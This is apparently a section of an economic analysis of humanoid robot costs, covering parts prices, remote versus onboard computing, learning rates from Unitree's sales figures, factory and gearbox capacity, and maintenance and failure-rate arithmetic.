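Estimates of the hands' share of parts costs are fairly close. The share is about 13 percent for both the wheeled humanoid in TMTPost and Roland Berger's advanced robot, and Miller puts it at 17 percent, or about $9,500, for the second-generation Optimus. That robot's legs cost much more, at about $21,000. Hands are already getting cheaper, but Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, finds that competition has had less effect on high-precision parts, where technical barriers keep many manufacturers out.

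### Force sensors and calibration

A robot that handles fragile objects or works beside people needs to measure how hard it is pushing. A six-axis force sensor, usually in the wrist or ankle, measures force in three directions and twisting around three axes. A load slightly bends a piece of metal inside the sensor, and gauges on the metal convert the bending into electrical signals.

No two sensors respond identically, and a push in one direction also slightly affects the readings for other directions. The manufacturer therefore has to apply known loads to each sensor and record how it responds. This calibration takes skilled work and precise equipment, and McKinsey finds that little of it is automated. Unlike motors and batteries, these sensors benefit little from the large production volumes of the car and consumer-electronics industries.

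Even so, their price has fallen sharply. Parts that are expensive because few companies make them can become much cheaper once more companies learn how. A joint manufacturer quoted by TMTPost says leading Chinese suppliers now sell six-axis sensors for 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 a year earlier. For a robot with four sensors, this would save 48,000 to 100,000 yuan ($6,900 to $14,000).

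### Why the range is so wide

The cheapest humanoids leave out much of this hardware. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes an open design that uses 3D-printed pieces and affordable motors and costs about $2,500 in parts, not counting the builder's time. So far, it is a pair of legs with no arms or hands, and the developers have demonstrated an early program for standing. They intend it for researchers who can wire and calibrate a robot themselves and who will keep a power cut-off within reach.

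A company can sell a complete small robot for less than that. Ngo (2025), in *How China's Noetix builds a humanoid robot cheaper than an iPhone*, describes Bumi, a 94-centimetre humanoid priced at 9,998 yuan (about $1,400). Its maker attributes the low price to in-house parts, a simpler structure and local suppliers. A supplier of robot joints told TMTPost that robots at this price mostly do without high-precision sensors and have fewer joints.

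Small size saves more than it might seem to. If two robots have the same proportions and density, weight grows with the cube of height. The torque needed to hold up a limb is its weight multiplied by its length, so torque grows with the fourth power:

torque ratio = (height ratio)⁴

A 170-centimetre robot therefore needs about 11 times as much torque as a 94-centimetre one. At the midpoints of Roland Berger's two height ranges, the torque ratio is about 3.1, and the actuators in its advanced robot cost 3.2 times as much as those in its entry-level one. The close match may be a coincidence, since cost doesn't have to rise in proportion to torque, but the difference in torque still makes a cheap child-sized robot poor evidence of what an adult-sized one would cost.

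The highest estimates include robots that must carry loads, work long shifts and use tools. They also include custom parts made in small runs, some of which will become cheaper with volume. The $2,500 and $150,000 bills of materials are therefore estimates for different machines, and neither gives the cost of a robot that can replace a factory worker.

### The computer on the robot and the computer elsewhere

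Of all a robot's parts, the computer has costs most like those of a language-model business, because the robot maker can sometimes move it to a data centre and share it among robots. SemiAnalysis finds companies divided over whether to do this. Figure runs its model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence, which develops robot models, runs one of them on a remote chip.

Battery capacity limits how powerful a computer a robot can carry. A typical humanoid has a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours. A data-centre chip needs liquid cooling and draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts, which would empty the battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still. Nvidia's leading robot computer, the Jetson Thor, draws 40 to 130 watts but has about a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chip. This is one reason why leading robot models have about 5 to 14 billion parameters,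 while the largest language models have trillions.

A robot can share its computing with a data centre. A large model in the data centre processes the camera images and plans the next movements a few times a second, and a small model on the robot turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The robot must still have enough onboard computing power to balance and stop safely if the connection fails.

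SemiAnalysis tested remote computing with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates a short video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. Each answer covered 1.6 seconds of motion, so the next had to arrive within that time. One B300 chip could serve seven robots, with 99 percent of answers arriving within 1.16 seconds. SemiAnalysis assumed that the chip was near the robots, and it used a shortened calculation without checking how well the robots would perform their tasks.

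At seven robots per chip, an eight-chip server can run 56 robots. Suppose it costs $400,000, like the server in the depreciation example in the previous section:

- The server costs about $7,100 per robot, in addition to the small computer that each robot still carries.
- Spread over five years of continuous use, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 18 cents per robot per hour.
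- If robots work staggered shifts and only half of them run at any time, the server can support 112 robots at about $3,600 each.

At McKinsey's share of 10 to 15 percent, computing costs $3,000 to $4,500 in a robot with $30,000 of parts and $15,000 to $22,500 in one with $150,000 of parts. On these assumptions, remote computing would raise the cost of the cheaper robot unless many robots shared the server, but it could lower the cost of the more expensive one. However, an onboard Thor would run DreamZero far too slowly to control a robot, so a company that wants to keep all computing on board has to use a smaller model.

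Even when robots use remote servers, computing doesn't always scale as it does for language models. Batching doesn't help with DreamZero because a single robot already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so the 57th robot needs another server. Models that go straight from images and instructions to movements, without generating video as DreamZero does, leave more of the chip idle, so one chip can serve many robots in a batch.

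### How much better AI can save

Better AI can reduce the cost of computing in a robot, as it has for language models, but computing is only part of the BOM. If its share is *s* and its cost falls by a factor of *k*, the whole BOM falls by

saving = *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

If computing accounts for 15 percent of a robot's bill of materials (BOM), a tenfold fall in the cost of computing would reduce the BOM by 13.5 percent. A thousandfold fall, like the one in the price of tokens between 2021 and 2024, would reduce it by just under 15 percent. In the wheeled humanoid that TMTPost describes, the base, arms and hands cost 130,000 of the 150,000 yuan, so a free computer would save less than 20,000 yuan.

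Robot makers may not take even this saving. Developers have used cheaper computing to run larger models, and successive Jetson computers have had 32, 64 and 128 gigabytes of memory. SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's gross margin on Jetson computers in the mid-60s percent, so only about a third of what a robot maker pays covers the cost of producing them.

### Can better software replace precise hardware?

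The formula assumes that the rest of the robot stays the same. But better control software might also let engineers choose cheaper actuators and sensors, which would save far more. If actuators make up half the bill of materials and software lets a company use actuators that cost half as much, the total falls by 25 percent, which is more than the company would save if the computer were free.

Legs provide good evidence that software can replace a force sensor. A joint with a high gear ratio is stiff, so a push on the foot hardly turns the motor, and the robot needs a separate sensor to measure the force. With a ratio of 5:1 to 10:1, the same push turns the motor backwards, and software can estimate the force from the motor's current. Humanoid.guide calls the two approaches "the $1,000 sense" and "the $0 sense". The second still adds some cost, because a lower gear ratio requires a larger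 motor for the same torque. Cheaper force sensors may also remove much of its advantage.

Software can also help compensate for flaws in cheap parts. Hugging Face's developers record how their robot actually moves, replay the recording in a simulator and adjust the simulator until its movements match the real ones. A control program trained in the adjusted simulator can then allow for friction and other flaws in the real joints. Morgan Stanley lists AI algorithms among the methods Chinese suppliers are using to close the precision gap, along with new designs, materials and manufacturing processes.

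Cameras can also compensate for imprecise joints. A robot that can see its hand is a millimetre to the left of a hole can move it to the right, so its joints don't need to be accurate to a tenth of a degree. This works less well when the hand blocks the view or when the robot has to react faster than the model can process an image, and the robot then needs touch sensors or accurate joints. A second encoder can measure the backlash in a cheap gearbox, but it adds to the robot's cost.

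Other limits are purely physical. Software can't make a motor stronger than its magnets and coils allow, and if the motor overheats, software can only slow the robot down. According to Humanoid.guide, heat limits joints more than the type of motor does. Better control can reduce the shocks that wear out gears, but a company that buys weaker gears may lose that benefit.

Cheap robots have so far proved useful mainly outside industry. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026), a company host describes how a $13,500 Unitree G1 controlled by GPT-6 slowly fetched a bottle of water from another room. Better AI had given a cheap robot a new ability, though fetching a bottle requires little strength or precision. Chen also reports that less than 5 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from factories and other industrial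 work.

ENGINEAI, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, makes a stronger claim. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that a robot for practical work in factories and homes now costs less than 100,000 yuan ($14,000), down from more than 1 million three years ago. Cheaper computing alone couldn't produce a tenfold fall, because computing is too small a share of the bill of materials. Most of the saving must have come from the mechanical parts and sensors, whether through better software, simpler designs or lower prices from suppliers.

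Software can therefore reduce the cost of a robot's body, but mostly by allowing a cheaper design for the next model. An update can improve a robot a customer already owns, but it can't recover the money the maker spent on its gears.

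## Manufacturing in volume and how far costs fall

A robot maker can also cut the cost of each robot by building more. If volume pushed the marginal cost down far enough, robot makers could earn software-like margins while still building every machine. Unitree's accounts, the best available, suggest that unit costs fall by very roughly 15 percent each time output doubles. At that rate costs fall a long way over time, but each doubling takes twice as many robots as the last.

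### What changes with volume

High volume justifies tools that make each part cheaper. Suppose a machine shop can cut a robot's thigh from a block of aluminium for $80. A foundry can cast the same part for $8, but the mould costs $300,000. Casting is cheaper once the maker needs more than about 4,200 thighs, enough for 2,100 robots. At 100,000 thighs, the mould adds $3 to the cost of each one, bringing the total to $11.

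Designers can get some of the benefit of higher volume without selling more robots, by using the same parts several times in each one. Figure has filed for a patent on a humanoid whose 42 actuators come in only seven sizes, according to *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, an analysis of the industry's patents and supply chain. For 10,000 robots, suppliers would make an average of 60,000 actuators of each size, instead of 10,000 of each if all 42 were different.

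Suppliers give discounts on large orders partly because their own costs fall. A gear factory that makes one size all week doesn't have to keep stopping to reset its machines. According to Intelligent CIO, the research firm Forrester also expects savings from buying motors, sensors and batteries from suppliers to the car and drone industries, and from using plastic gears where loads are low enough.

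*Humanoid Robots in 2026* puts assembly time at 40 to 60 hours per humanoid, which would cost $1,200 to $1,800 at $30 an hour. That time also falls as workers gain practice, and engineers can redesign the steps that slow them down. Threading cables through joints and calibrating the finished robot are still hard to automate.

Small improvements in quality also make a large difference, because each robot has to pass many inspections. The Chinese humanoid maker Leju has 77 quality checks on its newest production line. If a robot had a 99 percent chance of passing each check, 46 percent of robots would pass all 77 without repairs. Raising that chance to 99.9 percent would increase the share to 93 percent.

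### Wright's law

In the 1930s the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since applied the same rule to many other products. In the form that Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, use for power plants, Wright's law is

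cost = *a* × *X*ᵇ

where *X* is cumulative output, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a negative number. Doubling *X* multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the learning rate, the percentage fall with each doubling, is 1 − 2ᵇ. When *b* is −0.322, for example, the learning rate is 20 percent.

If a humanoid costs $60,000 to make and the maker wants to cut that to $20,000, cumulative output has to grow by a factor *g* such that *g*ᵇ = 1/3. At a learning rate of 20 percent, *g* is 3 to the power of 1/0.322, or about 30. The last column of the table assumes the maker has already built 10,000 robots.

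| Learning rate | *b* | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output | Robots built by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −0.152 | 10.4 | 1,380-fold | 13.8 million |
| 15 percent | −0.234 | 6.8 | 108-fold | 1.1 million |
| 20 percent | −0.322 | 4.9 | 30-fold | 300,000 |
| 25 percent | −0.415 | 3.8 | 14-fold | 140,000 |

A difference of a few percentage points in the learning rate greatly affects how much money the maker needs. If customers refused to pay more than $20,000 from the start, a maker with a learning rate of 20 percent would lose about $2.2 billion before its costs fell to that price. At 15 percent, it would lose about $6 billion.

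Nobody knows the learning rate of a young technology in advance. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) find that learning rates for new technologies are scarce and highly uncertain, so they test 15, 20 and 25 percent for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They also point out that costs don't always fall with volume. Solar panels have become much cheaper as volume grew, but nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide.

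Even at a good learning rate, robot costs fall slowly compared with the price of using language models. The price of GPT-3-level tokens fell a thousandfold in three years. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost of a robot falls a thousandfold after 31 doublings, or a two-billion-fold increase in the number of robots built.

### Unitree's four-legged robots

Four-legged robots are a better test than humanoids of how far costs fall with volume, because Unitree has sold them in the thousands for several years. The table's sales and cost of sales figures for these robots come from Unitree's prospectus.

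| Year | Robots sold | Cost of sales | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,121 | 67.2 million yuan | 21,500 yuan |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 111.5 million yuan | 15,600 yuan |
| 2025 | 23,037 | 301.9 million yuan | 13,100 yuan |

Annual sales grew 7.4-fold over the period, or 2.88 doublings, while the cost per robot fell to 61 percent of its 2023 level. The fall per doubling was therefore

1 − 0.61^(1/2.88) = 16 percent

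Wright's law uses cumulative output rather than annual sales, but the prospectus's figures start in 2023, and Unitree has sold four-legged robots since 2017. Counting only sales from 2023 onward gives a learning rate of about 14 percent. Including the earlier sales would raise it. If there were 3,000 of them, for example, the rate would be about 18 percent.

Costs fell by 24 percent per doubling of annual sales between 2023 and 2024, but by only 10 percent per doubling between 2024 and 2025. If each doubling cut costs by 16 percent, Unitree could halve its cost again by selling about 375,000 robots a year, but at 10 percent it would have to sell more than 2 million. For comparison, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that all makers together built about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025.

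A change in product mix could account for much of the fall. Unitree sells small robots to consumers and large ones to industry, and its average cost drops when consumers buy a larger share, even if neither kind gets cheaper to make. Suppose a consumer model costs 8,000 yuan to make and an industrial one 60,000. A fall in the industrial share of units sold from 26 to 10 percent would by itself lower the average cost from about 21,500 yuan to 13,200.

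Unitree reports that its consumer model, the Go2, made up more of its sales in 2024, when the average cost fell fastest. It says better production methods and cheaper purchasing also cut costs. Larger industrial models made up a growing share of revenue over the period, which would have raised the average cost. Without the cost of each model, outsiders can't separate these effects, so 16 percent is a rough guide at best.

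The average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell more slowly, from about 80,000 yuan in 2024 to 61,000 in 2025, while sales rose from 412 to 5,215 robots. That is only 7 percent per doubling of sales, and some of the fall came from selling more of the mid-sized G1 and fewer of the full-size H1. However, the humanoids share parts with Unitree's four-legged robots, so they benefited from the company's earlier production from the start. Combined sales of both kinds grew 3.7-fold, and the cost of a humanoid fell by 13 percent per doubling of combined sales.

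Falling prices can make learning look much faster than it is. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* compares humanoids with solar panels and batteries, and cites a leading manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. Those figures match Unitree's prices, which fell by about 70 percent, but Unitree's cost per humanoid fell by only 16 percent over the same two years. In 2023 it sold just five humanoids, at very high margins, to buyers who had few alternatives.

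### Why purchased parts set the floor

Materials already made up most of Unitree's cost of sales in 2023, and their share rose further in 2025.

| Share of cost of sales | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 73 percent | 73 percent | 82 percent |
| Labour | 14 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Factory overhead | 13 percent | 15 percent | 10 percent |

Unitree attributes the change in 2025 to more practised workers following more standardised steps, and to selling more humanoids, for which materials make up a larger share of costs. Dividing all of its labour costs by the number of robots it sold gives about 3,900 yuan per robot in 2023 and 1,900 in 2025, a fall of about half even as the company moved towards more expensive machines.

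Unitree has little left to save inside its own factory. Eliminating all labour and overhead would cut its cost of sales by only 18 percent. A 10 percent discount on parts would save as much as eliminating assembly labour. Robots that assembled other robots would therefore do little to lower Unitree's costs unless its suppliers used them too.

The cost floor can fall, because suppliers have labour and overhead of their own. Metals and other basic materials made up less than 1 percent of Unitree's purchases in 2025, while mechanical parts made up 51 percent, and electronic and electrical parts about 22 percent each. Much of what Unitree spends on purchases therefore covers suppliers' workers, machines and profits, and these amounts could shrink per part as suppliers grow. The savings seem modest so far. Unitree says the prices of its main materials were generally stable from 2023 to 2025, although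 it reports some savings from buying in larger quantities.

Robot makers buy too few of some parts to affect their price. Denain and Rivière put world production of cameras at 7 billion a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Doubling the number of robots would barely change the cumulative output of cameras, bearings, wiring or batteries. These parts may still get cheaper as carmakers and phone makers improve them.

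If *C* is the robot's present cost and *m* is the cost of the parts that don't respond to robot volume, Wright's law applies only to the rest:

new cost = *m* + (*C* − *m*) × *g*ᵇ

If $15,000 of the $60,000 robot's cost is for such parts, the maker has to cut the other $45,000 to $5,000 to reach $20,000. At a learning rate of 20 percent, this takes a 920-fold increase in output instead of a 30-fold one. If these parts cost $20,000 or more, volume alone can never get the robot to $20,000.

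### Factories in 2026

Humanoid production is growing fast, but estimates for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint count 19,100 and more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counts more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The market researcher IDC puts the world total at nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body gives a figure of more than 40,000 for China.

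Definitions probably explain part of the gap. Unitree, for example, leaves wheeled robots out of its count. In 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, so its figure also depends on the stage counted. The disagreement matters less for Wright's law, because the highest estimate is only about one doubling above the lowest.

AgiBot, a Shanghai company, is the largest maker by these counts. It built its 15,000th robot in June (Jungco, 2026, *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*) and had built 20,000 in total by September (Global Times, 2026, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*), a pace of about 20,000 robots a year.

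Unitree is close behind, with about 18,000 two-legged humanoids built by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It had built 6,270 by the end of 2025, so it made about 11,700 in a little over seven months. That is roughly 19,000 a year, close to its 2026 target of 20,000.

Leju and its partner Dongfang Precision opened a line in the city of Foshan in March 2026. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* describes 24 assembly stages and an output of one finished robot every 30 minutes. If each robot takes 40 to 60 hours of labour, keeping up that rate requires 80 to 120 people working at once. To meet its target of 10,000 robots a year, the line has to run for 5,000 hours, or two eight-hour shifts on 312 days. Leju would also need many more buyers, since it sold only 609 full-size humanoids from 2023 to 2025.

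Tesla has the largest gap between current and planned output. In September it was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, but their hands kept breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). In October Tesla announced that production had begun on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called this an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers may receive their first robots in 2027. Tesla is also building a factory in Texas with a planned long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

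| Maker | Output | Target or planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | About 19,000 a year, at the pace of January to August 2026 | 20,000 in 2026 |
| Leju's Foshan line | One every 30 minutes while running | 10,000 a year |
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in September 2026 | 10 million a year in Texas, long term |
| Agility Robotics' factory in the US | 150–500 a year | 10,000 a year |

The figures for Agility, an American maker, come from Denain and Rivière, who also estimate how long new factories take to build. In China a company could build one in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. To build 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's car plant in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

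### Why suppliers hold back

Robot factories depend on parts suppliers, which have to decide whether to expand before they know how many robots manufacturers will build. McKinsey describes a circular problem in which suppliers won't pay for dedicated production lines while volumes are low, but volumes stay low while parts are expensive.

Suppose a supplier spends $50 million on a line that can make 500,000 gearboxes a year for five years. If it sells them all, the line adds $20 to the cost of each gearbox. If orders reach only a tenth of capacity, the line adds $200. With 20 gearboxes in each robot, the supplier's customers would have to build 25,000 robots a year to use the line's full output, more than AgiBot or Unitree builds now.

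A robot maker could solve this by committing to buy the gearboxes in advance, as Anthropic does with computing capacity years ahead. McKinsey finds that humanoid makers can't yet give such guarantees because their technology and timing are too uncertain. Many therefore make their own actuators, so each bears all the overhead itself. Others work with a supplier to adapt industrial parts, and have to repeat the work for each new robot. McKinsey expects suppliers to invest in volume production once they see predictable orders over several years, stable designs and common standards for connecting parts, none of which fully exists yet.

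Gearboxes are likely to run short first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year. Both types suit joints under heavy load, and the typical humanoid in their estimate needs six planetary and four cycloidal ones. Current production could therefore supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, and only if no other industry used these gearboxes.

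*Humanoid Robots in 2026* forecasts problems much sooner, with a shortfall of more than 80,000 gearboxes in 2028, when it projects demand for 100,000 humanoids. It gives the same figure for current world capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the millions that Denain and Rivière count unless it covers only a narrow class of precision gearbox. It also reports that new capacity takes two to three years to build, so a sudden rise in orders could raise prices before it lowers them.

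In wartime, governments have broken this kind of deadlock by paying for factories and guaranteeing orders. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. Denain and Rivière find that such shocks typically made annual production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before.

Some suppliers are already preparing for higher volumes. McKinsey describes a large car-parts company that signed three partnerships within five months to supply humanoid actuators. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese gearbox makers are expanding aggressively and accepting lower margins. On current plans, they expect gearbox output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

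### The case for a 97.5 percent fall

The most optimistic projections assume that robots will become cheaper in the way that solar panels did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could lead to robots that build factories and more robots. In a footnote, the paper works out what this might do to costs:

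1. The world builds about 10,000 humanoids a year and has built about 100,000 in total.
2. Output eventually reaches a billion a year. If cumulative output grows by the same factor of 100,000, it doubles 16.6 times.
3. With the same 20 percent learning rate as solar panels, the cost falls to 0.8^16.6 of its original level, or about 2.5 percent.

The paper estimates that the best humanoids cost about $100,000, so a 97.5 percent fall would bring the cost to roughly $2,500. That isn't physically absurd, because the paper also estimates that a car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid, and a robot that cost as much per kilogram as a $25,000 car would cost $2,500. But a humanoid has more precision joints per kilogram than a car, and carmakers have had a century of practice.

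The result depends heavily on the learning rate. After 16.6 doublings, the $100,000 robot would cost about $6,700 at 15 percent and $17,400 at 10 percent. Unitree's four-legged robots fit a rate near 15 percent overall, but 10 percent in the most recent year.

Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months, which implies a cumulative total of about 21,000 by the end of that year. Adding IDC's count for the first half of 2026 brings the total to about 46,000, less than half the paper's starting figure. Starting from the lower total leaves room for one more doubling, which makes the calculation slightly more favourable.

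The starting price is a bigger problem. Unitree's average humanoid already costs about $8,800 to make. The same 97.5 percent fall would bring that to $220, which would hardly pay for a battery and a computer. The forecast makes sense only for a robot that can do useful work, and nobody knows yet what hardware that robot will need.

The paper also applies one learning rate to the whole robot. Other industries already buy so many cameras, bearings and batteries that demand from humanoids won't double their cumulative production 16.6 times. Atouife and Jenkins add that manufacturers in different regions may learn separately if governments restrict trade or the movement of engineers. China accounted for about 78 percent of humanoid shipments in IDC's count. If Western makers learned nothing from Chinese production, they would start from a much smaller cumulative total and have to pay for their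 own doublings.

Reaching a billion robots a year is harder still. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) argues that the world could do it within five years by converting car factories, with the cost of a robot falling from $100,000 to under $10,000. If factories made as many robots per square metre as Denain and Rivière assume, a billion robots a year would need about 2,000 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also need 2,000 times the current supply of planetary gearboxes, unless designers found a way to do without them.

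Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, while the Forethought paper assumes that advanced AI and robots do much of the work. If robots also worked in mines, foundries and gearbox plants, they would reduce suppliers' labour costs, which are part of what a robot maker now records as materials. The paper accepts that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the early stages would be relatively gradual.

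Denain and Rivière give more useful numbers for those early stages. If robots became capable enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027, they consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If this brought the total ever built to 5 million, about 108 times the mid-2026 total, a robot that costs $60,000 now would cost about $29,000 at a learning rate of 10 percent, $20,000 at 15 percent and $13,000 at 20 percent. To get from $60,000 of parts to the $11,000 that Roland Berger projects for an advanced robot in 2035, the industry would have to build about 9 million robots at a learning rate of 20 percent, or 64 million at 15 percent.

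## Maintenance, breakdowns and human support

A robot keeps costing money after it leaves the factory because its parts wear out and need replacing. Published figures for this cost differ widely. Unitree sets aside about 1.3 percent of its revenue for warranty repairs. Agility Robotics plans to charge buyers of its Digit humanoid about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. This annual charge is 18 percent of the robot's $200,000 price. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the robots work and what each figure includes.

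### What wears out and why

Gear teeth wear as they slide against each other under load, and they wear faster once the grease between them breaks down. The thin cup in a strain-wave gear can also crack from repeated bending. At two bends per turn and an average of 1,000 turns a minute, it bends 120,000 times an hour. In a robot that works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, it would bend 2.9 billion times in five years. Worn gears usually loosen before they break, so the robot may start to miss its target while it still seems to be working.

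Engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing with the formula

life in millions of turns = (*C*/*P*)³

where *P* is the load on the bearing and *C* is the load at which 90 percent of bearings survive a million turns. Because of the cube, 26 percent more load halves the bearing's life. Walking is hard on bearings because every step is a small impact. In Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company estimates that its robots took more than 1.2 million steps in about 1,250 hours of work, or nearly 1,000 an hour.

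Cables that cross a robot's joint bend every time the joint moves, and eventually the copper strands inside them break. A partly broken cable is hard to find because the fault comes and goes as the robot moves. The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robots at BMW. It had three wrist joints in a tight space that was hard to cool, along with moving cables and a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist motors.

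A robot's fingers have small, delicate parts and are constantly in contact with objects, some of them sharp or heavy. They may also hit the floor first when the robot falls. Tesla's trouble with broken Optimus hands in September 2026 fits this pattern.

Batteries lose capacity with every charge. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) gives a running time of about four hours for both 1X's home robot, Neo, and the swappable battery packs in Apptronik's Apollo. If a four-hour pack lasts for 1,000 charges, it provides at most 4,000 hours of work. A robot working 4,800 hours a year would need 1.2 new packs a year, which would cost $3,000 at $2,500 each.

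Charging also takes robots out of service. Robozaps reports that two Digits work while a third charges, and that Agility is aiming for ten working robots for every one charging. Keeping 1,000 robots at work would take 500 extra robots today and 100 if Agility reaches its target. The current ratio is hard to reconcile with the 16-hour operating time that The Robot Report lists for Digit, unless the 16 hours include breaks for charging.

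Ordinary factory robots wear out too, even after decades of development. The welding robots in one BMW body shop have more than 600 welding tongs, and replacing a worn set can take hours because many of the robots are hard to reach. BMW Group says its Munich plant fitted sensors that measure friction in the tongs three times a shift, so that software can predict a failure before it stops the line.

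### Failure rates and availability

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the number of hours a fleet works divided by the number of times its robots fail. Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a robot is fit to work:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A humanoid has so many parts that it can fail often even if each part is reliable. If any failed joint stops the robot, the failure rates of the joints add up. With 28 joints that each fail once every 30,000 hours, the robot fails about once every 1,070 hours. If it also has 50 small actuators in its hands, as Optimus does, and each fails once every 10,000 hours, the robot fails about once every 170 hours. Not all of those failures would stop work, since a robot may be able to finish its shift with one broken finger.

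The effect of a low MTBF is easiest to see in a fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 16 hours a day and fail once every 500 hours. Each failure puts a robot out of service for 8 working hours while a technician reaches it, finds the fault and replaces the part.

1. Availability is 500/(500 + 8), or 98.4 percent, so about 16 robots are out of service at any time.
2. The fleet has 1,000 × 16/508, or about 31 failures a day.
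3. If each repair takes 3 hours of a technician's time, the fleet needs about 94 hours of repair work a day.
4. If a technician can spend 6 hours a day on repairs, the company needs about 16 technicians on duty.

| MTBF | Availability | Failures a day | Technicians on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 92.6 percent | 148 | 74 |
| 500 hours | 98.4 percent | 31 | 16 |
| 2,000 hours | 99.6 percent | 8 | 4 |
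| 10,000 hours | 99.9 percent | 1.6 | 1 |

The company would need to employ about 22 technicians to keep 16 on duty, allowing for days off. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost $1,760 per robot per year, before spare parts. At an MTBF of 100 hours, the technicians would cost about $8,000 per robot. Idle time also raises the cost of each hour the robot works.

An average failure rate can hide a problem that comes with age. New machines often fail because of assembly mistakes and old ones because of wear, with fewer failures in between. If gears last about 8,000 hours and each robot works 4,800 hours a year, a fleet could look very reliable for 20 months and then need thousands of gears at once.

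### Records from working robots

The best-known factory trial is too short to show this kind of wear. Figure's robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts during ten-hour weekday shifts. The Miami Herald reported that there were two robots. They logged 1,250 hours, which equals 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

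Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no number. Even with no failures, the 1,250-hour trial couldn't have shown, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the mean time between failures was much above 400 hours. If robots fail at a constant average rate of once every 417 hours, they have a 5 percent chance of working 1,250 hours without a failure, because *e*^(−1,250/417) is about 0.05.

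Figure had three targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. The *Miami Herald* reports Figure's claim that the robots met the speed and accuracy targets, but Assembly Magazine notes that Figure shared no data on this. At three parts per cycle, the published totals average one cycle every 150 seconds, though the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. Figure's account doesn't give the number of interventions.

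Digit has a much longer record, which Crowe puts at more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. Its customers include the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre, according to The Robot Report. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) estimates that about 75 Digits are in service, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. With 75 robots, the average would be about 870 hours each, or five months of eight-hour weekday shifts. Some must have worked far longer, because Schaeffler's South Carolina plant has run Digit in daily eight-hour shifts since early 2025.

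Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports on a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics firm GXO, where Digit has carried totes (plastic crates) since June 2024. Totes and operating hours measure how much work the robots did, but a fleet could reach the same totals with one breakdown a month or several a day if Agility had enough technicians and spare robots on hand.

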